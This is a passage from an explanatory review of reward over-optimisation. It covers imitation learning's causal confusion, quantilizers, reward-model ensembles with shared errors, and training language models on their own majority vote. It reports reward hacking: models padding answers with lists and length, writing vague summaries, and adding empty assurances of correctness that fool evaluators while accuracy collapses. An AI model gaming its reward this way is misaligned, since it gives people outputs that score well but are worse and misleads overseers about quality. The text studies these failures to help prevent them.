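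De Haan and colleagues also tried generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which lets a policy practise until its own attempts resemble the expert's. On Hopper, including the previous action in the policy's input made no significant difference to GAIL's performance. GAIL needed a lot of practice, though, about 1,500 runs, and it never did better than chance on the Atari games. The Hopper result suggests that the damage comes from measuring closeness to the expert only in situations the expert met, rather than from imitation as an aim. Compared with imitation that includes practice, this restriction makes the causal failure worse. It also makes the failure harder to detect, because the error on held-out recordings stays low.

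### Testing the cues

De Haan and colleagues propose a repair that also relies on practice, but much less of it. They train one network while randomly masking its inputs, so that it contains a policy for every possible subset. They then run policies with different subsets and use regression to estimate which inputs raise the reward. On MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the true causes within tens of runs. On two of the Atari games, Pong and UpNDown, it performed as well as policies that had never seen the previous action. In a second version, they ask the expert what to do in situations where the masked policies disagree most. That helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games.

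Both versions need inputs that separate causes from spurious cues. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's inputs together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with practice runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Camera images rarely separate causes from spurious cues, and *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) argues that learning to separate them is almost impossible without built-in assumptions. The tests were also fairly easy in one respect because the experimenters had added the misleading cue themselves, as *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out.

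Information from outside the recordings is not always enough. Lee had a simulated expert label the situations the drone itself got into, a method called DAgger. The share of successful missions rose from 0 to 21 per cent, but further rounds brought no improvement, and the drone still copied its last command on expert frames.

### Trusted and filtered bases

A defender of quantilizers can reply that the base distribution should be one people have good reason to trust. If the insurer deletes the unread rejections from its records, the quantilizer never makes one, whatever *q* is. But somebody has to go through the files to find them, because closing times don't identify them reliably. A clerk can also read and settle a simple claim quickly. The search also has to be thorough. If it catches nine in ten, about 0.2 per cent of the remaining decisions are unread rejections. An agent with *q* =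 0.1 then makes them 2 per cent of the time, as often as the clerks did, and one with *q* = 0.01 makes them 20 per cent of the time.

Deleting bad decisions doesn't fix the brake-light problem, because every driver in the recordings braked when he should have. The recordings would need cases in which the cue appears without the cause, or the cause without the cue. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a test whose data probably included such cases. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each method usually but not always appeared with a particular background colour. The robot relied on the colour and succeeded 44 per cent of the time. Identifying the demonstrations that caused its failures and rebalancing the data raised the success rate to 84 per cent.

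If colour and method had always gone together, rebalancing could not have separated them, and doing so would have required new evidence. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) get such evidence by varying the system's starting state. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look while they act. In the car example, they would presumably look at the pedestrian.

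## Averaging reward models that share the same errors

KL penalties and quantilizers limit how hard a proxy is optimised, but they don't improve the proxy. A reward-model ensemble is meant to improve it by combining the scores that several reward models give each answer. This helps correct mistakes made by one model, but not those that all the models share.

### Rules for combining scores

Four rules for combining the judges' scores are common: the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Researchers call the last two conservative because both lower an answer's score when the judges disagree. In the following example, five judges score three answers on the same scale as the goal.

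| Answer | Goal | Judges' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but excellent | 8 | 11, 10, 8, 6, 5 | 8.0 | 8 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Nonsense that fools two judges | 1 | 20, 20, 1, 1, 1 | 8.6 | 1 | 1 | −0.7 |
| Padding that all five overrate | 4 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

The mean picks the nonsense because two wildly mistaken judges outweigh three accurate ones. The median picks the excellent answer. The minimum and the penalised mean both pick the padding, the only answer on which the judges agree. The padding is better than the nonsense, and slightly better than the average of 3.6 from using one judge at random. But of the four rules, only these two conservative ones choose wrongly because of the shared error.

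Taking the median or the minimum requires the reward models' scores to be comparable. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between answers to the same prompt, so one model's scores may all be ten points lower than another's for no good reason. The minimum would then always come from that model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a training term that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

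### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Write judge *j*'s score as *q* + *e*ⱼ, where *q* is the answer's real quality and *e*ⱼ is an error with variance σ². Suppose there are *J* judges and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of *J* variances and *J*(*J* − 1) covariances, each ρσ² on average, divided by *J*²:

σ²(1/*J* + ((*J* − 1)/*J*)ρ).

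Averaging *J* independent judges would give a variance of σ²/*J*, so the panel is equivalent to *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)ρ) independent judges. With ρ = 0.6, five judges reduce the variance to 0.68σ², which makes them equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. A hundred judges are equivalent to 1.66, and the variance stays above 0.6σ² however many judges are added.

Correlations of about this size occur in practice. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models the same 1,000 items to judge and found an average error correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these unanimous mistakes, the models reported a contradiction that wasn't there, although contradictions made up only 16.5 per cent of the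 correct labels.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that a panel of four reward models from three model families was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. However, they measured the errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel, so the true figure may be higher.

The variance also matters when somebody picks the top-scoring of *K* answers. If the average error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance *v*, the chosen answer's score overstates its quality by at most √(2*v* log *K*) on average. For 32 answers and σ = 1, this limit is 2.63 with one judge and 2.17 with five judges at ρ = 0.6, and it stays above 2.04 however many such judges are added. If a developer goes from one judge to five but also searches through 163 answers instead of 32, the limit returns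 to 2.63.

### What disagreement can and cannot show

Developers often treat disagreement among the judges as a warning that a score is unreliable. A natural measure is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. If no judge is systematically more generous than another, its expected value is

σ²((*J* − 1)/*J*)(1 − ρ).

Adding this disagreement to the variance of the average error gives exactly σ², so disagreement measures only the part of the error that averaging removes. With five judges and ρ = 0.6, averaging removes 0.32σ², which shows up as disagreement. The remaining 0.68σ² stays in the combined score and doesn't affect disagreement. The average can therefore be fairly accurate even when disagreement is high, and low disagreement may mean that all the judges are right or that all of them are wrong in the same way.

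Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. In the table, all five judges give the padding a 7. They would give the same scores whether its quality is 4 and they all overrate it by 3, or its quality is 7 and they are all correct. More generally, we can add any amount to an answer's real quality and subtract it from every judge's error, using a different amount for each answer, without changing the scores or anything calculated from them, including disagreement. Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't help. Detecting a shared error requires either an outside check or an assumption about how the judges' errors arise.

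The outside check must also be accurate, because any noise in it appears as an error shared by all the judges and makes the panel look worse than it is. Two checks solve this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. Multiplying the two sets of error estimates and averaging the products then cancels the checks' noise. But such pairs may be hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out learned judges from different model families, the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where at least one of the two must have been a poor check.

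### Ensembles under optimisation

The first experiments, reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), were encouraging. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model stands in for the humans and defines the goal. The researchers trained five smaller reward models on its judgements, using the same data for all five and varying only the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples. In some runs they also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate the rate at which human raters disagree.

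Under best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 answers, there was no over-optimisation when each answer was scored by the ensemble's lowest score or by its mean score minus a variance penalty. Using the plain mean did lead to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. Under reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance-penalised mean reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. Without an ensemble, eliminating it took a KL penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

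This design left out one likely source of shared error. When people supply the judgements, a bias common to many raters, such as a preference for confident prose, can end up in every reward model. Here, the model that supplied the judgements also defined the goal, so its judgements could not be biased relative to that goal. The flipped labels were random, so they favoured no particular kind of answer.

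Eisenstein and colleagues studied three tasks. They used human judgements for two of them, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For the third, writing news summaries that agree with the article, they used reward models trained to detect whether one text supports another. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text the model learned from. They then fine-tuned each model on each task with five further seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

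On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they predicted the human preference between two Reddit summaries 71.4 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged once one of them was used to choose the outputs. When a model picked the best of 64 summaries, its own scores rose from 0.67 for an average summary to 2.88 for its picks. Models from the same pretraining run scored those picks at 2.63, and models from other runs scored them at 2.35. So roughly a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared when a model with different pretraining did the scoring, and scoring by models with the same pretraining revealed less than half of that exaggeration.

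An ensemble from five pretraining runs should therefore do better than one whose members differ only in fine-tuning, and it did. The table shows the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the chosen answer above one from the unoptimised model. The reward models being compared are the largest ones, and both ensembles average their members' scores.

| Scored by | Reddit summaries (best of 64) | Assistant answers (best of 32) |
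|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The choice of rule mattered less. For summaries chosen by the pretraining ensemble, the rates ranged from 88.3 per cent with the minimum to 90.0 per cent with the mean.

Reinforcement learning moved the outputs much further from the reference policy, and the larger reward model's scores began to fall while the training reward still rose. This over-optimisation happened most often with single reward models. With pretraining ensembles, it happened only when the members were the smallest size.

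However, the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM-2, a language model that had not been trained on this data, to compare the answers. PaLM-2 also rated the ensembles' results above those of single models, but its ratings showed more over-optimisation under reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's had. The larger reward model had failed to detect some of the errors it shared with the ensemble.

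### The habits that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific habits that training against a pretraining ensemble had failed to prevent.

- About 8 per cent of the assistant answers in the preference data contained lists, whether raters had preferred the answer or rejected it. After training, about half of the answers did.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length. The longest stretch of text they shared with the original post also doubled.
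- News summaries trained for factual agreement became shorter and left out numbers. A vague summary presumably contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

These figures measure how far the outputs drifted from the preference data, not how much each habit lowered quality. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries, so they may have welcomed some of the added length. But nothing in the data supports a sixfold increase in lists.

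Eisenstein and colleagues explain the habits by noting that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases but can be overconfident far from the training data, where they may all extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction. Optimisation pushes outputs into that region, so this is an extremal failure that all the reward models share.

Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, but some substitutes take less. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) trains eight components inside one reward model and then merges them. In most of the settings tested, the merged model outperformed ensembles combined by Coste and colleagues' three rules, although quality still declined after a peak. All eight components start as copies of the same layers, so they probably inherit the same errors from pretraining.

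### A four-model panel and a few known answers

In the experiments so far, the ensemble members shared an architecture and most of their training. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used a more varied panel. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on school mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. They gave each solution to an evaluator model with the question "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes" as the reward.

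Accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent when the model acted as its own evaluator, nearly matching training on the real answers. When Rentschler and Roberts kept training for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions became full of empty assurances that the answer had to be correct. One problem asked how much more a customer must order to reach an $18 minimum. His order came to $15, so the answer was $3. The model gave 12 as the answer at the start, wrongly totalled the order at $18, and then gave 12 again.

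Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had learned phrasings that most of the evaluators scored highly.

Averaging the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities lowers the score more when one evaluator disagrees than averaging the probabilities themselves would. If all four evaluators put the chance of "Yes" at 90 per cent, the average logarithm is −0.11. If one of them drops to 1 per cent, the average falls to −1.23. The panel still failed, even with this rule and evaluators of different origins.

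Giving the evaluator known answers worked much better. In a separate run with a single evaluator, Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer into the evaluator's instructions for 10 per cent of the problems, and accuracy stayed stable. With 1 per cent, accuracy declined only slightly. They did not combine known answers with the panel, so the experiment doesn't show whether the panel would add anything.

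The logarithm could be part of the reason one problem in a hundred is enough. If empty assurances raise the evaluator's probability of "Yes" from 90 to 99 per cent on ordinary problems, the model gains about 0.1 points per problem. If the evaluator has the correct answer and gives a wrong one a 1-in-10,000 probability of "Yes", the model loses about 9 points. That one loss roughly cancels the gains on the other 99 problems. Rentschler and Roberts suggest only that the known answers anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness.

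### Does penalising disagreement favour shared errors?

The experiments show that ensembles leave some shared errors in place. Critics could argue that a penalty on disagreement even steers optimisation toward those errors. The penalty removes the gain from exploiting an error that only one judge makes, so the errors left to exploit are the ones all judges make. It also lowers the scores of good answers on which the judges disagree. The first table shows that optimisation can shift toward a shared error. Replacing the mean with the minimum changes the choice from nonsense to padding. This raises the loss from the shared error from 0 to 4 points, although the total loss falls from 7 to 4.

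But penalising disagreement favours answers that exploit the judges' shared errors only if the judges disagree less about those answers than about good ones. Suppose instead that each judge's individual errors are normally distributed, with the same spread for every answer. Disagreement is then unrelated to both the answer's quality and the shared error, so penalising it changes each score by an irrelevant amount. On average, the chosen answer has no more shared error than before.

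None of these studies measured that directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In Coste and colleagues' runs with noisy labels, disagreement among the reward models grew about 2.5-fold when they trained on the mean score, but only about 20 per cent when they penalised disagreement. The penalised runs also ended with higher quality, so the penalty did more good than harm there, whatever its effect on shared errors.

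In Eisenstein and colleagues' reinforcement learning results with pretraining ensembles, at equal KL penalties, the plain mean scored higher than the mean minus the standard deviation in 16 of 19 settings for assistant answers. For Reddit summaries, the penalised mean scored higher in 9 of 15 settings. Most of the differences were small. The largest was for assistant answers with the smallest reward models and a weak KL penalty, where the plain mean scored 1.22 and the penalised mean 0.64. That difference would fit the critics' argument, but ensembles that differ only in fine-tuning should share more errors, and with those the penalised mean did better in the same setting, 0.24 against 0.04.

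Afrin and Shihab compared the rules on school mathematics problems, using five judges to choose among 32 answers. The minimum and the penalised mean both inflated the chosen answer's score more than the plain mean did, but there was no detectable difference in how often the chosen answer was correct. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3 per cent of the problems, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

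Eisenstein and colleagues tracked these habits only for the mean. An experiment could settle whether the penalty makes shared errors worse by training one model on the mean and another on the penalised mean, with the same five reward models, KL penalty and number of steps, and then counting the lists in each model's outputs. Until someone runs it, there is a sound mechanism by which the penalty could make shared errors worse, but little evidence that it does.

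If all the reward models make an error equally, averaging them doesn't change it. If only most of them make it, the effect of averaging is less clear. Lists rose to about half of all answers with three of the five individual reward models, and also with the ensemble. If the other two led to fewer lists, the ensemble was worse on this measure than either of them alone.

Switching from a single reward model to an ensemble removes no warning sign, because a single model cannot show disagreement. A developer may take agreement as proof that the scores are right and check fewer answers by hand, but none of these studies observed what developers do. Penalising disagreement does remove a warning sign that an unpenalised ensemble provides. Growing disagreement suggests that training has reached unfamiliar outputs, where shared errors are also more likely, and the penalty keeps disagreement low. A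 developer could instead keep one reward model out of training and watch its scores. However, the larger reward model in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments was used this way and understated the over-optimisation that PaLM-2 revealed, so the held-out model would also need different training data.

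## Training a language model on its own majority vote

A single language model can also act as a committee by answering the same question many times. The answers all come from the same weights, so they probably share even more errors than the scores of separately trained reward models do. Majority voting is still a good way to answer questions, but training the model on the winning answers can ruin it.

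### Voting without training

Language models choose their words partly at random, so repeated attempts at a problem can end in different answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 60 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. The majority of three attempts is then correct 65 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 attempts about 98 per cent. If the wrong answers differ from one another, the correct one can win with far less than half the votes.

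Like averaging, voting doesn't remove a shared error. If each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of giving the same wrong answer, the majority vote of 101 attempts is wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

On competition mathematics, the benefit is much larger than the harm. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on the 500 problems of MATH-500. A single attempt was correct 32.7 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 16 attempts was correct 65.0 per cent of the time.

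When majority voting is used only to select an answer, a wrong vote produces one wrong answer and leaves the model unchanged. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the vote to train the model. Each attempt that matches the majority answer earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The method doesn't need an answer key, which is expensive to produce. But the proxy is now agreement among the model's own attempts, which can increase without the model becoming more accurate.

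### One update with three attempts

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) works through the simplest case, a question with two possible answers. Suppose the correct answer is no, and the model says yes with probability *p* = 0.6. The model answers three times, and each answer that matches the majority earns a reward of 1. The update changes the log-odds of yes, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. Each rewarded yes contributes 1 − *p* to the change, and each rewarded no contributes −*p*. The total change is the average of these contributions over all three attempts, multiplied by a step size that the table leaves out.

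| Attempts saying yes | Probability | Change in log-odds of yes | Probability × change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | +0.400 | +0.0864 |
| 2 | 43.2% | +0.267 | +0.1152 |
| 1 | 28.8% | −0.400 | −0.1152 |
| 0 | 6.4% | −0.600 | −0.0384 |

The average change is +0.048, so the wrong answer becomes slightly more likely and has a better chance of winning the next vote. For any *p*, the two split votes cancel, and the unanimous ones leave an average change, or drift, of

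*p*³(1 − *p*) − *p*(1 − *p*)³ = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

The average change is positive whenever *p* is above one half. It peaks at about *p* = 0.79 and falls towards zero as *p* approaches 1, so a model trained on one question alone gets locked into the answer it initially favoured. True labels would reward only the attempts that answer no. The average change would then be −*p*(1 − *p*) = −0.24, five times as large and in the opposite direction.

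### Gains, then collapse

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the accuracy of 64-attempt votes by Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent. Single attempts also ended above the initial 66.4 per cent. They could not have done so if every question had simply locked into its initial majority answer, so some learning must have carried over from one problem to another.

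Liao and colleagues report similar gains for smaller models. TTRL raised the single-attempt accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 from 32.7 to 73.0 per cent, and that of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 4.4 to 40.0 per cent. Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. Qwen3-4B rose from 0 to 36.4 per cent on AIME 2024, a harder competition, but responses could not exceed 2,560 tokens, so the model may partly have learned to finish within the limit.

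Longer training can undo the gains. As Ding reports, Shafayat and colleagues found in 2025 that the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, until in the extreme the model gives the same answer to every problem. If a model always writes 0 as its final answer, all its attempts agree and earn the full reward. This happens even if the working above the 0 leads to the correct answer, because the vote compares only final answers.

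In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) observed such a collapse with 1,024 training problems. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science problems at first, but after 500 steps it collapsed toward a single output. Only models specialised in mathematics improved under majority voting. Liao and colleagues reported gains for general models, but they trained on the test problems themselves (without the answers), while Rahman and colleagues tested on separate benchmarks.

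Ding, He and colleagues (2026) found that training was stable on up to 128 problems, but that models trained on 512 or more consistently exploited the reward. If a model only locked into its own majority answer on each problem separately, adding problems should make no difference.

### A parameter that every question shares

Ding explains the dependence on numbers by adding a shared parameter, *v*, to the yes-or-no model. The log-odds of yes on each question become *u* + λ*v*, where *u* is specific to that question and λ measures how strongly *v* affects it. Changing *v* moves all questions toward yes or toward no, as a general preference for a number or an answer format might. With *N* questions, each *u* receives one *N*th of the training signal, but *v* receives signal from all of them.

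Suppose the model favours yes on half the questions and no on the other half, giving its favoured answer a probability of 60 per cent each time. The drifts for the two halves are +0.048 and −0.048, so their effects on *v* cancel. If random variation in the attempts then shifts *v* so that the probability of yes rises from 60 to 61 per cent on one half and from 40 to 41 on the other, the drifts become +0.0523 and −0.0435. These no longer cancel, so *v* moves further toward yes, which increases the imbalance again.

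The nudge shrinks when the model is more confident in its answers. If the probabilities of yes start at 90 and 10 per cent and rise to 91 and 11, the drifts are +0.0672 and −0.0764, so *v* moves back. The drift peaks at a confidence of about 79 per cent. A common shift grows below that level and shrinks above it.

Training also makes each question more confident, so there is a race. The questions need a number of updates proportional to *N* to pass 79 per cent, while the common shift grows at a rate that doesn't depend on *N*. A larger set therefore gives the shift more time. By the end of the race, the shift has grown by a factor of about exp(λ²*N* log(0.096/*F*)), where *F* is the initial drift and 0.096 is its peak value. If it is then large enough to reverse the questions that lean the other way, every question ends with the same answer. This happens above a critical number of questions,

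*N*_c ≈ log(1/δ)/(λ² log(0.096/*F*)),

where δ is the size of the random nudge that starts the process.

In Ding's simulations, the numerator is about 2.64. With λ = 0.1 and the drift of 0.048 from the example, the critical number is about 380. The shift grows 2.4-fold with 128 questions and 35-fold with 512. These results match He and colleagues' finding closely only because of the choice of λ, which Ding did not measure in any language model.

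### Tests of the theory

The simulations included the sampling noise and started with correct majorities on 80 per cent of questions. Above the critical number, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80 to 50 per cent. As λ fell from 0.28 to 0.035, the critical number rose from 60 to 5,750, close to the inverse-square relation in the formula. When every question started above the 79 per cent boundary, no answers changed, even in runs ten times as long. But the simulations use the same equations as the theory, so they mainly confirm that the approximations hold.

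A harder test used a small Transformer, the kind of network that underlies language models. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits added up to more than the last three. After training briefly on true labels, the model trained on the majority vote of three of its own answers. In one version, none of the six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six collapsed with 512 or more.

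Ding also built a version without the shared parameter. It scored each input, scored it again with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one score from the other, so anything that pushed all answers the same way cancelled out. None of its 168 runs, which used up to 2,048 problems, collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared bias back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed, which is good evidence that a shared direction can cause the collapse.

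The theory was much worse at predicting which runs would collapse. Ding measured the initial network's couplings between problems and used them to simulate training. The simulation put the chance of collapse on the correct side of 50 per cent in 71 per cent of cases, but always predicting collapse would have been correct in 73 per cent. Its average predicted chance of collapse was 46 per cent, while 71 per cent of runs collapsed. For one confident network, the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared shift, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The simulation did rank the runs fairly well by risk.

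Ding attributes some of the errors to couplings that change during training, but concedes that this doesn't explain the failures in the version with the built-in shared parameter. The study also didn't include a pretrained language model.

### Wrong labels that cancel out

Wilson and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about majority voting. They computed the updates that majority-vote rewards and true labels would each produce from the same attempts at the same problems. They then measured the cosine between the two updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

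Even two true-label updates from different problems had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, because much of each update is specific to its problems. After correcting for this, Wilson and colleagues estimated the cosine between majority-vote and true-label updates at 0.997 to 1.013 on five models. (Sampling error can push the estimate above 1.) All the estimates were consistent with the two kinds of update pointing in exactly the same direction.

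A wrong vote does so little damage because training on a problem barely changes the model's answer to that problem. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, each problem contributed less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on it. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base contained 76 problems with wrong majority answers. On 82 per cent of them, the majority-vote update would still have made correct attempts more likely, because the other problems in the batch outweighed the wrong label. In the three-attempt example, updates from other questions could likewise outweigh the +0.048 drift toward the wrong answer.

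The effect of the errors therefore depends on whether they point in the same direction. A hundred errors of size 1 add up to about 10 if their directions are unrelated, and to 100 if they share one. True-label updates partly share a direction, so in a large batch their total outgrows that of any number of unrelated errors, but it cannot outgrow the total of errors that also share a direction.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues flipped some of the true labels on attempts by Qwen3-1.7B-Base, either at random or by a single rule that marked the longest correct attempts as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table gives the corrected cosine between the update from the flipped labels and the update from the true labels.

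| Labels flipped (approx.) | At random | By the common rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

When the rule flips 30 per cent of the labels, the update points slightly away from the correct direction. Random flips weaken the update but leave its direction intact, although the 30 per cent figure is too noisy for a confidence interval. If each label has a 30 per cent chance of being flipped, the wrong labels cancel part of the signal and reduce its expected size to 40 per cent of what it would be without flips.

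Majority voting mislabelled only 7.5 per cent of these attempts, and its errors on different problems were about as unrelated as those of a random reward. A learned reward model did slightly worse, with a cosine of 0.982 and an interval that excluded 1. It favours the same kinds of answers on every problem, so its errors add up.

However, similar updates produced models of different quality. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with true labels. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the model's majority vote over 64 attempts on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7 per cent to 77.2 per cent in the first run and 84.5 per cent in the second. Single-attempt accuracy rose by similar amounts, 23.7 and 26.2 points respectively.

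### From unrelated errors to shared ones

In both accounts, errors do lasting damage when they share a direction across problems, but the accounts mostly describe different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues analysed 20 steps of 256 problems each, enough to cover less than a fifth of their set of about 29,000. Rahman and colleagues saw collapse after 500 steps, and Ding's simulations usually went through the whole set 300 times.

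The yes-or-no model shows how unrelated errors could become shared ones. Suppose the model initially gets 60 per cent of attempts right, whether the correct answer is yes or no. Votes of three are then wrong 35 per cent of the time on both kinds of question, and the wrong votes are split evenly between yes and no. Now let the shared parameter drift until the model is right 70 per cent of the time on the yes questions but only 49 per cent of the time on the no questions. Votes are then wrong on 22 per cent of the yes questions and 51 per cent of the no questions, so about 70 per cent of the wrong votes say yes. The errors no longer cancel as they did at the start, and they push the model further toward yes.

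The data from Wilson and colleagues show a faint sign of such a build-up. Over nine training steps, the errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for true-label updates. The errors therefore accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Nine steps are too few to tell whether this is the beginning of a collapse or an effect that would stay small indefinitely.

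Errors in fixed labels can't change with the model in this way. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer before training. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent of the labels wrong, but Llama models on both subjects, and Qwen on graph problems, got worse at 50 per cent. Majority voting updates its labels as the model changes, which may be why training can collapse even when fewer labels are wrong at the start.

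Taking the votes once, before training, and keeping them would stop the labels from drifting, but the model would learn more slowly. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the frozen starting model were almost as accurate as fresh votes, but that training on them produced far less of the update that true labels would produce.

The two accounts also lead to different advice. Wilson and colleagues recommend a supply of fresh and varied problems, so that the same errors don't recur. In Ding's model, a shared shift grows while questions are undecided, and a larger set keeps them undecided for longer. Ding therefore suggests using small batches of problems or starting with those on which the language model is already confident. Neither recommendation has been tested in a long training run with a language model.

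### Checking the votes with a tool

Liao and colleagues propose a repair that gives some attempts more votes than others. A second language model, the verifier, turns the reasoning in each attempt into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the attempt's answer, the attempt gets, for example, five votes instead of one. Suppose 40 of 64 attempts give the same wrong answer and 24 give the correct one. If 2 of the wrong attempts and 8 of the correct ones pass the check, the correct answer wins by 56 votes to 48.

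This outperformed plain TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8 to 20.8 per cent on AIME 2024, but only from 73.0 to 74.6 per cent on MATH-500, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. The difference was much larger on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, where plain TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1 to 48.6 per cent, while checking with a logic solver raised it to 78.5 per cent.

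The check is only partly independent of the attempts. The program follows each attempt's reasoning, so an attempt that misreads the problem but then calculates correctly may well pass. The verifier also made mistakes, judging about 73 per cent of attempts correctly in the main experiment. Giving extra weight to the attempts that passed worked better than counting only those attempts. With a very weak verifier, the labels became less stable than under plain voting.

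The three mathematics benchmarks contain at most 500 problems each, so these results provide little evidence about whether the check would prevent a collapse on larger sets. The check should help if the tool keeps rejecting the answer the model is drifting toward.

### Predicting which answer will win

The outcome is partly predictable before training. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies multiple-choice questions with ten options. When two answers start out close, a few random votes can decide which of them training makes permanent. In the simplest version of their theory, the second-place answer wins if normally distributed noise exceeds the leader's initial advantage. In a real network, an update to one answer also changes the scores of the others, so Hwang and colleagues measured these side effects before training and included them in a simulation of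 how the answers compete.

They made forecasts for three language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The forecasts were measured by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. In the main tests, with one question at a time, their forecasts scored 0.12 to 0.16, which was 0.057 to 0.084 lower than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes.

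Hwang and colleagues also trained models on up to 64 questions together. In sets of 64, the initial leader won on 68 per cent of questions, close to the forecast of 67 per cent, compared with 83 per cent without sharing. Answers shifted toward particular letters, much as the simulation had predicted. This is evidence from actual language models that training on questions together can push them toward the same answers, although the answers were single letters and the sets were far smaller than 512.

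The forecasts can show where a few true labels might change which answer wins, but not which answer is correct. A question on which a wrong answer leads by a wide margin would look settled, so somebody would have to check such questions against an outside source.

### A balanced set of wrong answers

Collapse makes all answers the same, so an obvious remedy is to reward balance. Ding added a bonus for keeping the answers in each batch evenly divided between the two options. The bonus still lets the model become confident about individual questions, and it prevented collapse in the simulations.

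In the Transformer, 7 of 8 runs without the bonus ended up giving nearly every input the same answer, and none of the 24 runs with a sufficiently large bonus did. But accuracy still fell to about chance, and the network became confident in an arbitrary rule that divided the inputs roughly in half. Ding explains that blocking one shared direction let the next strongest take over. The loss of accuracy was about as large as without the bonus, but harder to notice because the network no longer repeated one answer.

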